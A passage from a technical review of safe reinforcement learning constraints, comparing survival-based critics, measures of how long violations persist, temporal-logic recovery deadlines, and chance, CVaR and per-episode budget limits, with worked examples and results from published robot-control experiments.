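The discounted total is the average of $G_T$, the cost accumulated by the random time $T$, and survival is the average of $e^{-\lambda G_T}$. Milosevic and colleagues describe the distribution of $G_T$ with a *violation-depth profile*. For each amount of cost $b$, the profile gives the discounted time a policy spends with accumulated cost at least $b$. Multiplying the profile by $1-\gamma$ gives the probability that $G_T$ is at least $b$, and the area under this scaled curve is the discounted total.

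In general, survival doesn't determine that area. Suppose a policy can incur a cost only on its first step. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a 10.9% chance of a cost of 25 gives a survival value of 0.90 and an expected total of 2.7. A 10% chance of a cost of 1,000 gives the same survival value but an expected total of 100. Raising the cost further hardly lowers survival, so the expected total can grow without limit while survival stays at 0.90.

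Survival does determine the total if the scaled profile is a simple exponential, $\Pr(G_T \ge b) = e^{-b/\tau}$. The discounted total is then $\tau$ and the survival value is $1/(1+\lambda\tau)$, so a limit of $d$ on the discounted total is equivalent to requiring

$$S(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda d}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$ and the converted Safety Gym limit of 2.5, the required survival is 0.8. The sample episodes do not have exponential profiles, but this threshold happens to give the same results as the discounted limit, with only the early run failing.

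The exponential form also implies that every run has incurred some cost by time $T$, since $e^{-b/\tau}$ approaches 1 as $b$ approaches zero, so a policy that is usually safe cannot have this profile. Milosevic and colleagues checked the profiles of policies trained without constraints on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. Ant and HalfCheetah, two running robots with speed limits, came closest to the exponential form, but their fitted $\tau$ was still 34% and 20% above the actual discounted total, respectively. The paper is inconsistent about Hopper, which its table lists as a match and its text as a mismatch. Once training makes any of these robots safer, its profile should move further from the exponential form.

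### Tests on humanoids and Safety Gymnasium

Milosevic and colleagues built two algorithms on this critic. VT-MPO extends MPO, and AS-SAC extends SAC, both standard methods that can reuse old data. The new algorithms differ in whether a term that regularises the policy still counts after the imaginary process has ended.

The main test was natural walking in simulated humanoids, the largest with 90 muscles. The reward was 1 minus muscular effort, and the summed violations of the gait limits determined the continuation probability. The constant 1 in the reward already acts as a survival bonus, so the multiplier was kept at zero throughout training. The comparison method, Effort Weight Adaptation, keeps changing the weight on effort during training.

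On the largest humanoid, VT-MPO reached its best match with human gait after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the other method. The best matches were similar, at 62.9% and 64.6%, and VT-MPO's training was steadier. Milosevic and colleagues warn that the step counts do not measure how fast the methods converge, because neither method optimises the gait match, which can peak early and then decline. They also searched extensively for the limits that gave the best gait match, so the result depends on both that tuning and the treatment of violations.

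This test also did not enforce a chosen level of survival. With a fixed multiplier and a fixed $\lambda$, the designer learns only after training how much survival the policy achieves. On a smaller humanoid, the estimated survival was 0.69. A policy trained for survival alone did no better, at 0.68, so the bonus was strong enough in that case. Milosevic and colleagues leave full tests with a required level $\rho$ to future work.

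Safety Gymnasium was a harder test of the link to total cost, because its limit of 25 applies to the cost of a whole episode. The table shows reward and then cost after a million steps, averaged over five runs. MPO-PID is the closest comparison for VT-MPO because it is MPO with a running multiplier on the total cost.

| Task | VT-MPO | AS-SAC | MPO-PID | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 829, 1.3 | 2,779, 0.4 | 543, 33.7 | 1,522, 20.0 |
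| HalfCheetah | 2,021, 1.6 | 2,608, 0.2 | 2,498, 47.9 | 1,163, 18.2 |
| Humanoid | 2,683, 0.3 | 5,549, 0.0 | 2,500, 1.1 | 881, 7.2 |
| Hopper | 1,293, 0.2 | 681, 3.5 | 1,269, 76.7 | 1,115, 18.8 |
| Racecar Circle | 1.0, 7.3 | 26.6, 22.6 | 1.0, 9.8 | 1.6, 21.5 |
| Point Push | 1.8, 13.4 | −0.3, 80.7 | 2.4, 30.0 | 0.4, 18.3 |
| Point Goal | 15.6, 59.6 | 25.6, 57.6 | 12.9, 29.5 | 8.2, 32.8 |
| Car Button | 15.5, 303 | 0.1, 311 | 0.5, 61.8 | −0.8, 41.0 |

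VT-MPO and CPO each met the limit on six tasks, AS-SAC on five, and MPO-PID on two. On the first four tasks, which limit speed, both survival methods kept costs near zero, and at least one of them earned more reward than CPO. Part of that advantage probably comes from their reuse of old data, because CPO learns slowly and a million steps is a short run for it.

On Point Goal and Car Button, the survival methods hardly constrained the robot. VT-MPO's cost was 59.6 on Point Goal and 303 on Car Button, no lower than the 56.5 and 250 of MPO without any constraint. After three million steps, AS-SAC met the limit on Point Goal with a good reward, while VT-MPO still missed it. On Car Button, AS-SAC met the limit only with a negative reward.

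Changing $\lambda$ didn't solve the problem on Car Button either. As with a fixed penalty coefficient, none of the five fixed values tested with AS-SAC gave a policy that was both safe and useful. A value of 0.005 gave a reward of 11.3 at a cost of 232, and 0.1 gave zero cost and zero reward. The other three exceeded the limit and earned almost nothing.

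## Measures of how long violations last

The overheating motor fails in the early run but survives the scattered episode, because it can cool between overloads. Totals, averages and survival values don't capture this difference, because they can weight a violation by when it happens but not by whether the robot was already unsafe one step earlier.

### Why ordinary constraints miss persistence

An expected sum of costs depends only on the policy's *occupancy* $\mu(s,a)$, which is how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

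$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

For endless runs, these are the long-run or discounted visit frequencies used as variables in linear programming. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets the discounted frequencies as a mixture of the system's initial and long-term behaviour. For a finite episode, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses the expected number of visits to each state-action pair at each time step. None of these frequencies or counts shows whether two visits to a danger zone were consecutive.

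Suppose a robot is either safe or in danger at each step. If it enters danger with a probability of 0.01 per step and leaves with a probability of 0.39, it spends $0.01/(0.01+0.39) = 2.5\%$ of its time in danger, in runs of about 2.6 steps. A second robot with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.039 also spends 2.5% of its time in danger, but in runs of about 26 steps. A limit on the long-run average doesn't distinguish between the two robots. If both start out safe, a discounted total with a factor of 0.99 is even slightly lower for the second robot, at 2.00 compared with 2.44 for the first, because the second takes longer to first enter danger.

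Adding a cost for every action that keeps the robot in danger separates the two robots only slightly. The first takes such actions at 1.5% of steps and the second at 2.4%, although the second's runs are ten times as long. In other cases, no choice of costs separates the policies' long-run averages. For example, one policy might use a timer to spend exactly 25 steps in danger after every 975 safe steps, while another enters danger with probability 1/975 at each safe step and leaves with probability 1/25 at each dangerous one. Both policies take every action in every state equally often, so every cost function has the same long-run average under both. Yet about 1.7% of the second policy's runs last more than 100 steps.

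To separate these policies, the designer needs a cost that depends on the trajectory. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such a cost can express more than a sum over steps.

### Four measures of persistence

The table shows four such measures for the sample episodes. A *run* is an unbroken series of unsafe steps. The moving average starts at zero and follows $z_t = 0.9\,z_{t-1} + 0.1\,c_t$, so the weight of a cost falls by 10% at each later step.

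| Measure | Scattered | Early run | Late run | Single severe step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cost in any 50-step window | 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Longest run | 1 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Sum of squared run lengths | 25 | 625 | 625 | 1 |
| Peak of the moving average | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 2.5 |

All four measures separate the scattered episode from the two long runs, and none depends on whether the long run comes early or late. The two measures based on run length count unsafe steps and ignore their severity, so the severe collision scores no worse than a light brush. The window and the moving average use the costs themselves, so they reflect severity. However, the window measures how concentrated the violations are rather than how long they last without a break, since 25 unsafe steps alternating with 25 safe ones would also score 25.

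All four measures depend on the past, so the agent needs state augmentation to learn them. Three are also peaks rather than sums, so they don't split into a cost for each step. The simplest remedy is to record a cost of 1 whenever the current value is above its permitted level and limit how often that happens. Alternatively, the designer can add the running maximum to the state and record only its increases, which add up to the peak.

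The window needs the most memory. To know when each old cost drops out of a 50-step window, the agent has to observe the previous 49 costs. With binary costs, there are $2^{49}$ (about 563 trillion) possible histories, so a table of values is impractical. A neural network needs only 49 extra inputs, but the cost critic has to learn that the risk falls at the exact step when an old violation leaves the window. Storing subtotals for blocks of ten steps would take less memory but be slightly inaccurate.

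A single counter is enough to track the longest run of unsafe steps. It goes up by 1 at each unsafe step and returns to 0 at the first safe one. The critic's estimate has to jump at each reset, because a robot at the edge of a danger zone may be one step from breaking the limit if its count is 24, but has plenty of time if its count is 0.

The sum of squared run lengths uses the same counter and is an ordinary total. Because $n^2 = 1 + 3 + 5 + \dots + (2n-1)$, the designer can record a cost of $2k-1$ at the $k$-th step of each run. The 25th step in a row then has a cost of 49, and a standard algorithm with a running multiplier needs no other change. In the two-state example, the first robot would average about 103 per 1,000 steps and the second about 1,257. The drawback is that the total is noisy. About 2% of the second robot's runs last more than 100 steps, and each of those adds more than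 10,000 to the total, so the critic has to learn from rare, very large costs.

The moving average needs only one extra number in the state, because its next value depends only on its current value and the new cost. *Sauté RL* uses the same property to summarise past costs in a remaining budget. The average also changes smoothly, which should make the critic easier to train. But it levels off during long violations. With binary costs it reaches 0.93 after 25 unsafe steps and 0.995 after 50, so it hardly distinguishes a long violation from one twice as long. A decay closer to 1 would make it level off later.

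All of these settings, like a discount factor, need converting when the step length changes. Going from 10 to 50 steps per second turns a 50-step window into a 250-step window and a decay of 0.9 into about 0.979. Each squared run length would grow by a factor of 25 unless the designer measured runs in seconds. A run counter also becomes easier to reset, because one safe step now lasts only a fiftieth of a second.

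### How an agent can exploit each measure

Training finds whatever behaviour earns the most reward within the limit, so a designer should check the worst behaviour that each limit allows. If the cost is binary and the designer sets each limit so that one isolated run of five unsafe steps is just acceptable, the patterns in the next table also meet those limits.

| Measure | Limit | A pattern within the limit | Unsafe steps in 1,000 |
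|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run | 5 | Five unsafe, one safe, repeated | 834 |
| Moving average | 0.41 | One unsafe, two safe, repeated | 334 |
| 50-step window | 5 | Five unsafe, 45 safe, repeated | 100 |
| Sum of squared run lengths | 25 | 25 isolated unsafe steps | 25 |

The run counter is by far the easiest to exploit, because one safe step resets it to zero. The window allows regular short bursts of unsafe steps, but never more than 10% of the time. It must slide one step at a time to enforce this limit over every stretch of 50 steps. If the designer divided the episode into fixed blocks of 50 steps, the robot could take ten unsafe steps in a row, five at the end of one block and five at the start of the next.

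A limit on the sum of squares also limits the number of unsafe steps, since each one adds at least 1. But the sum is still sensitive to short interruptions. If the robot makes the 13th step of a 25-step run safe, the sum falls from 625 to 288. The motor would hardly benefit, because one normal step cools it by only 1 degree, and it would still fail in the second half of the run. The peak of the moving average falls only from 0.93 to 0.90, which matches the small effect on the motor much more closely.

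The moving average is therefore the best of the four at detecting a run that the robot has broken up artificially, and the sum of squares is the best at preventing endless short violations. A designer who wants both properties can combine a moving-average limit with a limit on the plain total, which requires a second multiplier. Resetting a run counter only after ten safe steps in a row also makes it harder to exploit, reducing the worst repeated pattern from 834 unsafe steps to 335. These comparisons follow from the definitions, but a trained agent may not find the worst pattern.

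### Windows in published work

*Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) studies the strictest version of a window limit, in which every block of $w$ consecutive actions must belong to a permitted set, even during learning. The agent observes its previous $w-1$ actions, but it must also look ahead, because a history can satisfy the limit so far and still leave no permitted way to continue. For example, a robot that has used up its five unsafe steps cannot leave a room without breaking the limit if the only way out leads through a danger zone.

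Their results help explain when pulses earn more reward than a steady action. Suppose that mixing two permitted blocks always gives another permitted block, that rotating the order of actions within a block never makes it forbidden, and that the reward gained from each further increase in an action's strength never rises. Then repeating one action forever is optimal if the episode length is a multiple of $w$, and close to optimal otherwise. A limit on total speed within a window can meet these conditions, so steady moderate driving does as well as alternating between fast and slow. A choice between safe and unsafe does not meet them, because the robot cannot be half in a danger zone, so pulses may earn more.

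Window limits make learning harder because two actions may each be safe to repeat forever while every route from one to the other breaks the limit. Hosseini and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that starts with the wrong action can never switch, so its regret grows linearly with the number of steps. When every usable history can reach every other within $D$ steps, their general method has a regret of roughly $n\sqrt{T} + nD + w$ over $T$ steps, where $n$ is the number of features describing an action. They tested their approach on recommendations that must not repeat the same categories too often, and on choosing between language models under a spending limit. It never broke the window limit and earned about as much reward as the comparison methods.

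These problems are simpler than controlling a robot. The agent chooses every entry in the window, and past actions affect only which actions it may take next. A robot's costs also depend on chance, so the robot cannot always guarantee which costs the next window will contain.

Researchers in formal verification use another kind of window. A window opens at each step and closes as soon as the average since that step is acceptable, and every window must close within a fixed number of steps. *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (2013) introduced this rule as a stricter alternative to the long-run average, which, as *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* (2023) points out, allows bad stretches of any length.

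With a permitted average cost of 0.1, a window that opens at an unsafe step of the scattered episode closes after 10 steps. The window that opens at the start of the early run closes after 250 steps, because 25 divided by 250 is 0.1. The window that opens at the single severe step also takes 250 steps to close, and the late run's windows are still open when the record ends. This measure therefore responds to both duration and severity. *Life is Random, Time is Not* (2019) applies these windows to Markov decision processes and reports that algorithms for the related two-player games run in time polynomial in the size of the model and the window. However, these algorithms need a known model, which deep reinforcement learning usually lacks.

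### Recovery deadlines and temporal logic

Many safety requirements take the form "return to safety within $k$ steps". *Temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about order and timing, expresses this as

$$\Box\big(\text{unsafe} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,k]}\,\text{safe}\big).$$

The box means "at every step" and the diamond means "at some point in the next $k$ steps". An episode breaks the rule exactly when its longest run of unsafe steps exceeds $k$. With $k=24$, the early run fails by one step, and the late run also fails. With $k=30$, nobody can tell whether the late run fails, because the record ends before the deadline. The designer has to extend the episode or decide in advance how to count an unfinished recovery.

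The deadline is a run-length limit, so one safe step is enough to satisfy it. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) avoids this by requiring the system to recover within a time $\alpha$ and then stay safe for at least a time $\beta$. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) scores the two requirements separately, with a negative score meaning failure. With $\alpha = 20$ and $\beta = 50$, the robot in the early run recovers 5 steps late but then stays safe for far longer than required. In the scattered episode, it recovers 19 steps early but stays safe for only 39 steps, 11 too few.

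An algorithm can handle a temporal logic rule by translating it into an *automaton*, a small machine that reads the episode step by step and moves between a fixed set of states. For a deadline of 24 steps, the automaton has 26 states, one for each count from 0 to 24 and one for a missed deadline. Adding the automaton's current state to the agent's observation makes the rule depend only on the present again. *ILCL* (2025), which learns temporal rules from demonstrations, trains its policies this way with a Lagrange multiplier. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022) instead gives the agent its most recent states, as many as the rule needs. The same deadline needs 25 of them, which expands an observation of 60 numbers to 1,500, while a counter would add only one number.

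*Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) combines the automaton with the remaining time, because an agent that has not yet satisfied the rule must hurry as the episode nears its end. Before each action, the method calculates a worst-case probability of satisfying the rule in time. If this would fall below the required level, the agent stops exploring and takes the action that brings it closest to satisfying the rule. The guarantee applies from the first training episode, but the designer has to know which transitions are possible and which are reasonably likely. The combined state space is also large, with 2.6 million states for a grid of 100 positions, a 26-state automaton and 1,000 time steps.

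The automaton still needs a cost. Recording 1 only when an episode breaks the rule gives the same sparse signal as a joint chance constraint. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, instead count how many states in the episode violate a condition. For a recovery deadline, this would mean counting overdue steps. With $k=10$, the sample episodes have 0, 15, 15 and 0 overdue steps. Shortening a run from 25 steps to 20 lowers this cost, even though both runs miss the deadline.

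Another way to grade success is a *robustness score*, which replaces "safe" with a distance, such as metres from the edge of a danger zone, and counts distances inside the zone as negative. "At some point" becomes the largest distance within the deadline, and "at every step" becomes the smallest of those largest distances. If a robot is 0.3 metres inside the zone, then 0.1 metres inside, then 0.2 metres outside, a window covering those three steps scores 0.2. If it ends 0.05 metres inside instead, the window scores −0.05. The score gives partial credit for getting closer to the exit, but it doesn't measure duration, so a robot that stays 0.05 metres inside for one step too long scores the same as one that stays there for 100 steps too long.

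### Experiments with duration rules

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, trained agents on three Atari video games with a rule against moving in the same direction four times in a row. An automaton counted repeated actions. The agents observed its state and received a fixed penalty for each violation. The table shows the settings with the fewest violations. The ordinary agents' rewards are the same for every rule tested, which suggests that they trained without a penalty.

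| Game | Ordinary agent: violations per 100 steps, reward | With penalty and automaton: violations per 100 steps, reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 13.59, 272 | 0.45, 297 |
| Seaquest | 9.74, 2,250 | 2.71, 1,859 |
| Space Invaders | 10.88, 605 | 5.39, 599 |

The agents learned to obey a rule about consecutive steps, with little or no loss of reward in two of the games. But the test doesn't show how much the automaton contributed, because the penalty alone might have caused some of the reduction in violations. Quint and colleagues also compared a constrained algorithm with and without the automaton's state in Safety Gym, and including the state led to fewer final violations in 9 of 12 environments. However, the automaton in that test tracked the distance to the nearest hazard, so the improvement doesn't show whether tracking duration helps.

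They also tried spreading the cost over the steps before a violation. If $q$ is the automaton's state before a step and $q'$ its state after, the extra cost is

$$\beta\big(\gamma\,\Phi(q') - \Phi(q)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets its size and $\Phi$ is higher when the agent usually commits a violation soon after reaching that state. The agent pays as it approaches a violation and gets a refund if it backs away. For the rule on repeated moves, the settings with the fewest violations did not use this extra cost in any of the three games. In Seaquest, one setting that did use it earned 2,340 with 4.43 violations per 100 steps.

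A stricter method replaced any action that would complete a violation with the agent's next preferred action. This filter brought violations to zero, but the agents did not always learn the rule. When Quint and colleagues removed the filter after training, violations rose to 8.30 per 100 steps in Seaquest and to 14.62 in Space Invaders, more than the ordinary agent's 10.88 in that game. The filter also needs a permitted action to be available at every step. This is true for a player who can always choose another direction, but not for a robot in the middle of a danger zone, which cannot get out in one step.

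In power grids, limits on how long an overload can last come from the equipment. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes Grid2Op, a grid simulator in which a line disconnects after three consecutive time steps of overload. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the line then stays out for 10 steps, and that one agent disconnects overloaded lines itself to avoid permanent damage. In the simulator used in *Real-time scheduling of renewable power systems through planning-based reinforcement learning* (2023), the rule also depends on severity. A line carrying up to 135% of its limit shuts down after four consecutive steps of overload, while a line above 135% shuts down at once. If a cost of 1 stood for a mild overload and 25 for a severe one, the line would survive the scattered episode and shut down in the other three. Because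 these rules are built into the simulated grid, an agent can learn them from their consequences without a separate constraint.

Other power equipment must stay in one state for a minimum time. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems for safe reinforcement learning, records a cost when an agent tries to switch a generating unit on or off too soon. The agent needs the same kind of counter to track how long the unit has been on or off, but here the violation is leaving a state too early.

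When nobody can write down the safety rule, a model can learn it from whole trajectories that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024), the model also summarizes the history, and the policy observes this summary. A policy without the summary could not fully comply with the constraint, which is direct evidence that the agent needs some memory of the past.

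The most direct published measure of persistence is the expected maximum number of consecutive cost steps, which Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) propose for comparing how safely algorithms explore. They object that the expected total cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones, but their measure only partly solves this problem. It distinguishes long violations from brief ones but ignores how severe they are, so an episode with a single severe cost step scores 1, the same as an episode whose cost steps are scattered.

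No published experiment seems to compare a window limit, a run-length limit, squared run lengths and a moving average by training the same algorithm on the same task with each. No published work seems to use squared run lengths or a moving average as a constraint in reinforcement learning, so the argument for them relies on calculations like those above.

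## Expected cost and the cost of each episode

Adding up costs over time gives one total per episode. The totals differ between episodes of the same policy because chance affects the starting state, the robot's actions and their results. A second step therefore combines the totals into the single number that the limit applies to, and the standard constraint uses their mean.

Suppose a *steady* policy takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode, while an *erratic* policy takes none in 19 episodes out of 20 and 500 in the twentieth.

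| Measure | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of a total above 25 | 0 | 5% |
| Mean total of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |
| Chance of any unsafe step | 100% | 5% |

Both policies exactly meet a limit of 25 on the expected total, and a Lagrange multiplier penalises them equally. If each unsafe step scratches a shelf, the repair bills are the same in the long run, so the mean is the right measure. If each episode exposes one worker to a poison and 25 units is a tolerable dose, the steady policy harms nobody and the erratic one harms one worker in 20. But if a single unsafe step can kill, the steady policy is far worse.

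The erratic policy also makes training noisy. 36% of the time, a batch of 20 episodes contains no bad ones, and the multiplier then falls even though the policy is no safer.

### Limits that separate the two policies

A *chance limit* on the total cost $C$ restricts how often an episode may exceed $d$:

$$\Pr(C > d) \le \delta.$$

With $d = 25$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the steady policy passes and the erratic one fails. With $\delta = 0.05$, both pass, and the erratic policy would still pass if its bad episodes had 1,000 unsafe steps instead of 500, because a chance limit does not measure how far an episode exceeds $d$.

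*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does measure this. At level $\beta$, it is the mean total of the worst share $\beta$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C) = \min_\nu \left\{ \nu + \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C-\nu)\big] \right\}.$$

The best threshold $\nu$ is the total cost at which the worst fraction $\beta$ of episodes begins. For the erratic policy and $\beta = 0.1$, half of the worst tenth of episodes have a total of 500 and half have a total of 0, so the CVaR is 250. The formula gives the same answer at $\nu = 0$, since $0.05 \times 500 / 0.1 = 250$. At $\beta = 1$ the CVaR is the mean, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it approaches the largest total. Some papers state the level as $1-\beta$, so "95% CVaR" usually refers to the worst 5%.

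The strictest option is a limit that holds in every episode, $\Pr(C \le d) = 1$. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an electric car that must not run out of energy before it reaches a charging station. Sometimes no policy can meet such a limit. If a passer-by might push the robot into a danger zone at any moment, an unlucky enough episode will have a cost above 25 whatever the robot does.

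Limiting every episode's total cost to $d$ also keeps the CVaR at or below $d$. A CVaR limit of $d$ keeps the mean at or below $d$ and the chance that an episode exceeds $d$ at or below $\beta$. A mean limit gives only a weak guarantee about single episodes. Since costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the share of episodes with a total above $d$ is at most the mean divided by $d$. To guarantee with this bound that at most 5% of episodes exceed 25, the designer would have to lower the mean limit to 1.25.

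### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

A robot can't keep each episode under a limit unless it knows how much cost it has already incurred. *Sauté RL* therefore adds the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state. The budget starts at $z_0 = d$, and after each step

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, the update is plain subtraction. With discounting, dividing by $\gamma$ expresses the budget in units of cost at the current step, so the same budget allows more cost later in the episode. The division also makes the update rule the same at every step, so it doesn't need the step number.

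At a discount factor of 0.99, an unspent budget grows by about 1% per step. A discounted budget of 2.5 allows only two unsafe steps at the start of an episode. If the robot uses none of it before step 975, the budget grows to about 45,000, enough for 45,000 unsafe steps when only 25 steps remain. The late run therefore passes easily, as it does under a limit on the expected discounted total.

Costs are never negative, so a budget that falls below zero can't recover, and an episode meets its limit exactly when its budget never goes negative. *Sauté RL* replaces the reward with a large penalty at every step where the budget is below zero. This gives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem without a multiplier, in which the best policy depends on the state and the budget. As the penalty grows, the optimal value approaches that of the problem where every episode must meet the limit. The method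 changes the environment, so a designer can use it with any standard algorithm. The designer can also train one policy for a range of limits by starting training episodes with different budgets.

In an invented example, the warehouse robot can save time by crossing a danger zone, and each crossing costs 2 or 8 with equal probability, depending on how busy the zone is. Under a limit of 25 on the expected total, the robot can cross five times per shift, since the average cost per crossing is 5. But half of its shifts then exceed 25, because the total passes that limit whenever at least three of the five crossings cost 8.

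A robot that has to keep its cost within 25 on every shift crosses freely at first. Once less than 8 of the budget is left, it takes the long way round, because the next crossing might exceed the budget. If it always has another chance to cross, it makes 4.03 crossings per shift on average. It gives up about a fifth of its shortcuts and typically finishes with some budget left, but never exceeds the limit. Wachi and colleagues note that every-episode limits usually lower the reward in this way.

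The budget can also encourage violations. Unused budget has no value at the end of the episode, so a robot with 20 units left and 10 steps to go can ignore a binary cost. Once the budget is below zero, the penalty is the same for every action. A robot that has exceeded its budget through bad luck therefore gains nothing by leaving the danger zone, and a total cost of 500 is penalised no more than a total of 26 if the budget ran out at the same step. A designer who expects some episodes to exceed the limit needs a penalty that keeps growing with the cost.

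### Turning totals into per-step limits

Wachi and colleagues use the same recurrence to connect the seven formulations in their survey. The table shows all of them except the joint chance constraint.

| What the limit applies to | Limit on the expected value | Limit in every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted total | Expected total cost; expected count of unsafe states | Total cost |
| Each step, with one fixed limit | None | Cost at each step |
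| Each step, with limits that change over time | Expected cost at each step | Cost at each step |

Their main result is that, in each column, the formulation in the bottom row covers the others. A fixed limit is a special case of one that changes over time. For totals, the argument is that a step keeps the budget from going negative exactly when its cost is no more than the budget available:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \gamma^k c_k \le d \;\text{ for every } t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c_t \le z_t \;\text{ for every } t.$$

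The printed version of this result, the paper's Lemma 1, has an indexing error. Its sum stops at step $t-1$, which leaves out the cost of the last step. Suppose the plain limit is 25 and an episode has a total cost of 25 before its last step, which has a cost of 1. The printed sum never exceeds 25, but the last step's cost exceeds the remaining budget of 0. The lemma's proof correctly sums to the end of the episode.

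A more important problem is that the new per-step limits depend on the costs of earlier steps. In a two-step episode with an undiscounted limit of 1, the costs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both acceptable, so fixed per-step limits would have to allow a cost of 1 at each step. But then they would also allow (1, 1), which has a total of 2. The budget avoids this by setting the second step's limit to 0 if the first step cost 1, and to 1 if it cost nothing. An algorithm that expects a fixed schedule of limits, such as speed limits along a road, therefore can't use the budget's limits without state augmentation.

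For expected totals, the limit at step $t$ is the policy's own expected remaining budget, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_t]$. The equivalence is correct but circular, because the designer has to know the policy's expected past costs to set its limits. A training algorithm would have to recalculate the limits whenever the policy changed. Wachi and colleagues treat the limit for each time step as given in the general problem, so their claim that it covers expected totals holds only if those limits may depend on the policy.

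They consider per-step formulations promising because per-step constraints are easier to handle than cumulative ones. But rewriting a cumulative requirement as per-step constraints moves much of the difficulty into calculating the limits. They also report that the algorithms in widely used software libraries mostly address the expected total cost or the total cost in every episode. The seven formulations include neither CVaR nor a chance limit on the total.

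### Penalising only the episodes that exceed the limit

Jiang and colleagues cover those two cases with penalties. They add the cost so far to the state and penalise an episode only if its total cost $D$ exceeds the limit $d$. The penalty is then $\lambda D$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed coefficient. The steady policy therefore incurs no penalty, while the erratic policy incurs an average of $25\lambda$ per episode. Under the usual Lagrangian penalty, both would average $25\lambda$.

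A large enough coefficient guarantees a chance limit, by a short argument. Let $R$ be the best reward without any constraint and $R_{\text{safe}}$ the best reward of a policy that never exceeds the limit. That safe policy pays no penalty, so the optimal policy's average penalty can't be more than $R - R_{\text{safe}}$. Each episode over the limit pays more than $\lambda d$, which gives

$$\Pr(D > d) \le \frac{R - R_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda d}.$$

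If the two rewards are 100 and 80 and the limit is 25, a coefficient of 16 ensures that at most 5% of episodes exceed the limit. The designer doesn't normally know either reward in advance.

Changing the penalty changes the problem that training solves. If every episode whose cost exceeds $d$ gets the same penalty, the optimal policy is also optimal for some limit on the probability of exceeding $d$. If the penalty is proportional to the excess over $d$, the optimal policy is also optimal for some limit on the expected excess. Jiang and colleagues call the expected excess CVaR, but the two quantities differ. For the erratic policy, the expected excess is 23.75, while the CVaR at 5% is 500. With either penalty, as with any fixed penalty, the designer finds out which limit applies only after training.

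The published version, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, compares the approaches on a small example with a cost limit of 4. Two routes each earn 8 at a cost of 5, and a third earns 3 at a cost of 3. An every-episode limit allows only the third route, for a reward of 3. Penalising episodes over the limit gives an expected reward of 4 with a coefficient of 1.1. The Lagrangian penalty gives the same expected reward but needs a coefficient of 2.6.

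The example supports the method less strongly than it appears to. The penalised policies earn more reward because they must take each route at least 10% of the time, a rule that did not apply to the every-episode policy. Twenty per cent of the penalised policies' episodes therefore exceed the limit. Their expected cost is 3.4 by the example's own figures, although the paper gives 3.8. The best policy under an expected-cost limit takes a high-cost route half the time and earns 5.5, but neither method finds it.

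The experiments added these penalties to two standard algorithms, DQN and SAC, with five runs per setting. The SAC version also used the cost so far and an estimate of future cost to rule out actions likely to exceed the limit. On two Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks with an expected-cost limit of 15, this version earned the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. CPO earned about as much but exceeded the limit, while two other constrained methods, CUP and FOCOPS, met it but earned less reward.

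These tests compare average costs, so they provide little evidence about the second aggregation. For the CVaR-type limit, Jiang and colleagues compared their method with only one other, WCSAC, and describe their advantage on a traffic-merging task as marginal. They didn't test chance limits because they had no existing method to compare with.

### The worst steps and the worst episodes

CVaR can also apply to the costs of single steps. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) pool the steps of all episodes, weight them by discounting, and limit the mean cost of the costliest share $\beta$ of them. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

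This version can't distinguish the steady policy from the erratic one. If every step has equal weight, 2.5% of steps are unsafe under both policies, so the worst 5% of steps have a mean cost of 0.5 in each case. But it can distinguish mild violations from severe ones. The worst 1% of steps have a mean cost of 1 in the scattered episode and 2.5 in the episode with a single severe step. A designer might therefore use it for a quantity such as speed, where the size of the peaks matters.

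The method is also relatively easy to train. If the threshold $\nu$ stays fixed, each step has a cost of $\nu + \max(0, c_t - \nu)/\beta$, which a standard algorithm can add up over time. An outer loop adjusts $\nu$ and the Lagrange multiplier. In principle, each adjustment requires a nearly optimal policy for the current values, so the method needs more computation than a limit on the mean cost. Lee and colleagues prove that the Lagrangian version matches the original problem under an extra condition on the thresholds. Without that condition, the solution may be only approximate.

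The simplest Safety-Gymnasium robot was trained on four navigation tasks for 5 to 10 million steps, with random noise added to its actions. The table compares averages over the last ten evaluation episodes with those of unconstrained PPO.

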